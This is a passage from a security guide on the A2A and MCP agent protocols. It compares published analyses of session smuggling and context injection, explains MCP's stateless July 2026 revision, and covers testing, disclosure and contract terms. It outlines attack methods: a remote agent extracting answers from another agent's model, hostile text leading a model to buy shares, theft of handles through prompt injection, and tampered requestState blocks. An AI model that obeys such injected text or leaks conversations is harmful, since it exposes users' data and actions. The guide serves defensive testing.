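Unit 42 said that session smuggling revealed no vulnerability in A2A itself, while Lotfi and colleagues attribute eleven vulnerabilities to A2A's specification. They mostly describe different attacks. In session smuggling, B's agent asks questions that A2A allows, and the harm occurs because A's model answers them. In context injection, B's server sends A's conversation to company D, which can happen even if every model behaves as its developers intended.

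Unit 42 sees less risk where one administrator controls all the agents. It assigns the defence mainly to the software around the client's model. It recommends adding confirmation screens, checking that the conversation stays on topic, and showing users the agents' tool calls and remote instructions as they happen.

Lotfi and colleagues hold protocols to a stricter standard, counting a mechanism as missing if the specification demands an outcome but provides no way to achieve it. For example, A2A advises sending a credential directly to an agent that the request doesn't identify.

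The fact that other protocols share a weakness, as Unit 42 argues about smuggling, doesn't settle who should fix it. Any protocol that identifies only the immediate caller will lose the employee's identity along a chain, but a signed record of the chain would fix this in A2A. However, no field in a message can guarantee that A's model will refuse to buy shares. A2A could require confirmation for sensitive actions, but its designers don't know which actions are sensitive at A.

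To decide who should fix a problem, a tester can ask whether the protocol's specification could contain a rule that software can follow and a test can check. If so, the protocol's maintainers are at least partly responsible for fixing the problem. If the rule would amount to "the model must not be fooled", the deploying company needs a limit that works even when the model fails.

Signed Agent Cards are where the two teams come closest to direct disagreement. Unit 42 recommends using them to confirm an agent's identity and declared capabilities, though it accepts that they won't stop an attacker from subverting a trusted agent. Lotfi and colleagues don't think a signature can confirm capabilities, so they propose independent statements about skills.

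### What MCP changed in July 2026

MCP's revision of 28 July 2026 changed the division of work between the protocol and the people who use it. The maintainers explain this change in a release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) and in an earlier post on the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

In the previous version, a client and a server began with a handshake, and the server could issue a session identifier that the client included in every later request. If a company ran several copies of a server, it had to send each client back to the same copy or keep all sessions in a shared store. The revision removes the handshake and the session. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's name and capabilities, so any copy can answer it.

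Several of the other changes affect security directly.

| Subject | Rule since 28 July 2026 | Who has to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from server to client | A server may ask only while it is handling a request from that client. This used to be a recommendation | Server developers |
| Request headers | HTTP headers name the operation and the tool, and the server rejects a request whose body disagrees | Server developers |
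| Login responses | The client must check which login server a response came from before using it | Client developers |
| Client credentials | They work only with the login server that issued them | Client developers |
| Tool descriptions | Software must not automatically fetch outside addresses that a tool's data format refers to | Developers of clients and servers |
| Lists of tasks | The Tasks extension no longer has a list operation, because servers can't limit it safely without sessions | The extension's authors, who have removed it |

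The revision also specifies the names that MCP messages use for W3C trace identifiers, so B's developers have a standard way to continue a trace through a local tool.

A server that must remember something between calls can create a handle, such as a shopping basket number, which the model passes back with its next call. The maintainers prefer this to hidden sessions because the handle is visible to the model, which can use it with several tools.

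When a tool needs an answer from the user, the server returns its question along with a block of data called `requestState`. The client then repeats the original call with the answer and the same block. In the Model Context Protocol post on the release candidate, the sample question is whether to delete three files, and the block decodes to this:

```json
{"step":1,"files":["a","b","c"]}
```

The block is encoded but not encrypted, so the client can read and change it. If a hostile client replaced `c` with a file it had no right to delete, a server that trusted the block might delete that file. The maintainers don't explain in either post how to protect the block. A server can sign it, tie it to one caller, make it expire soon, and check the caller's permissions again before acting. A tester can check these protections by changing one file name and repeating the call, which the server should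 refuse.

### Has the work moved to developers?

In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026), who builds agent systems that use MCP, argues that the revision shifts enforcement from the protocol to endpoints and developers. Without lasting sessions, a gateway has to inspect every call, not just the start of a conversation, and servers have to tie each task to an identity. A handle is a piece of text in the model's conversation, so an attacker who can read that conversation, for example through prompt injection, might steal and use it.

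Kale also warns about MCP Apps, an extension that lets a server supply interactive web pages to display inside an AI application. An attacker who stored a script through a tool could have it run when another user opened the page. To protect against this, the maintainers put the page in a restricted frame, and any action the page starts needs the same consent as a direct tool call.

The network company Akamai reached a similar conclusion before the final release, according to SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026). Akamai says the revision removes older risks, such as unsolicited prompts from servers, but creates new ones when clients hold state or when a request's headers and body differ. Jaiswal's *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026), a guide to the release candidate on the Agentic AI Foundation's site, also presents the revision as a change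 in what the protocol is responsible for.

The maintainers' main reason was scale. They describe the stateless design as one of the changes developers requested most, because companies can now run MCP servers behind ordinary web infrastructure. Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates* reports that sessions had tied each client to the machine that held its data, which prevented Google from expanding its service in the usual way. Google helped found the working group behind the change. The maintainers also note that web services have long handled state with explicit identifiers.

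Kale is right about stored state, though the weakness isn't entirely new. A stolen handle works only if the server fails to check who is presenting it, and a stolen session identifier could work for the same reason. But developers can now make this mistake in more places, because each tool's developer designs handles separately, whereas a kit could manage sessions for all its users. A tester with two accounts should send one account's handle from the other, just as with A2A's `contextId`.

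Most of the rules in the table are new or stricter, so the wider claim that the protocol no longer handles enforcement is overstated. The new rules also address Akamai's concern about mismatched requests. A server that accepts a harmless tool name in the header and a dangerous one in the body breaks the specification, so its developers have to fix it.

### Tracing a finding to its owner

OX found the source of its flaw by following it from an application to an adapter and then to a kit. A tester can do the same for A2A by repeating a failed test and changing one part at a time:

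1. Run the test against a sample server built with the same kit and version as B's. If the sample fails too, the kit's maintainers probably need to fix it.
2. Run it against a server built with an unrelated kit. If that also fails, check whether the specification allows the behaviour or leaves it unclear.
3. If only B's agent fails, ask B to compare its code and settings with the sample's.
4. If the failure depends on a model obeying hostile text, try another model with the same instructions and tools. A large difference is worth reporting to the model's developer, but the company that chose the tools still has to restrict them.

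Whether a tester reports a defect or proposes a new rule depends on the specification's wording, as in Zheng and Zhang's categories. Many findings need both a quick fix and a lasting one.

| Finding | Repair | Who makes it | What A can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's server accepts expired tokens | Software patch | B, or the kit's maintainers | Ask B to revoke old tokens by hand |
| Company D can enter A's conversation | B ties each context to its owner, and A2A adds a rule on ownership | B and A2A's maintainers | Open a new context for each task, so that each holds less history |
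| A customer's text becomes a command on B's server | B accepts only commands it has prepared, and the kit gets a safer default | B and the kit's maintainers | Ask B to switch off customers' own tools |
| A's assistant can read every contract while it answers B | Narrower permissions | A | A can apply the repair itself |
| C can't tell which employee is asking | A common record of the delegation chain | A2A's maintainers, then every vendor in the chain | Let B request only data that all of A's employees may see |
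| B won't name the companies that receive A's data | Contract term | A and B | Withhold confidential data from B |

A specification change can take the longest to help, because vendors still have to install software that follows it. Lotfi and colleagues leave to future work whether their proposed fixes would break existing A2A software. B shouldn't wait for the outcome before separating its customers' conversations.

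### Where to send the report

A tester who finds a fault in B's service should report it to B. If the fault is in a kit, other vendors probably have it too, so the tester should report it privately to the kit's maintainers before anyone publishes it.

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) policy, researchers should report faults through GitHub's private advisory system on the affected repository and avoid public issues and discussions. The maintainers who receive a report check whether other official software development kits share the fault, so that all the fixes can come out together. If the specification is the cause, they refer the report to the specification's maintainers.

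The policy covers faults in the specification and the official kits, including login bypasses, leaked tokens and access to another customer's data. It excludes reports in which one side of a STDIO connection can only crash or stall the other, unless an attacker can also reach the faulty code over a network or use it to escape a sandbox. Under this policy, B would normally be responsible for its settings page, where a customer could enter a command.

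The best available evidence of how the A2A project handles reports is the disclosure of context injection and identity loss. Lotfi and colleagues are still working on both with the Technical Steering Committee, but they don't describe its decisions or give a date for a change. The case shows that the committee engages with reports about the specification, but one case isn't enough to judge how quickly it acts.

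The researchers mention reporting only these two findings privately, but their public repository contains the analysis behind all eleven. Vendors should assume, then, that attackers can read about the gaps while the committee is still discussing them.

### What is binding?

A MUST in A2A or MCP is a requirement for conformance, not a law. A vendor that ignores it can't truthfully claim to conform, and a SHOULD is weaker than a MUST. MCP's maintainers can withhold a top ranking from an official kit that fails their tests, but this gives them no power over B's private service.

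The protocols' security guides explain how to apply the rules and add their own advice. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) is for developers who build login flows, companies that operate servers, and security professionals who assess them. Model Context Protocol makes the receiving server responsible for checking that each token was meant for it. A2A's guidance leaves each vendor to set its own access rules and keep its own audit records.

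Government and industry bodies mostly address the companies that build and deploy agents. In May 2026, according to Kale, the US National Security Agency warned in guidance on MCP that adoption had outpaced the protocol's security model. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, lists insecure communication between agents among the ten main risks for agentic applications. NIST, the US standards agency, asks organisations in its AI Risk Management Framework to have policies for risks from other companies' software and data. Private companies don't have to follow any of this guidance unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires it.

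A's contract with B can make these recommendations binding. It could require B to refuse private webhook addresses, which A2A only recommends, and to check the owner of every context, which A2A doesn't clearly require. It should also name a contact for security reports and set repair deadlines, such as one day to contain a fault that exposes A's data and 30 days to fix a less serious one.

Faults in C's service need a separate term in A's contract with B, because A has no contract with C. B could promise to pass on A's reports and to stop sending A's data to C if C misses the deadline. The contract should also let A report a fault in a shared kit to its maintainers, since a strict confidentiality clause might otherwise leave B's other customers exposed to a fault that A knows about.
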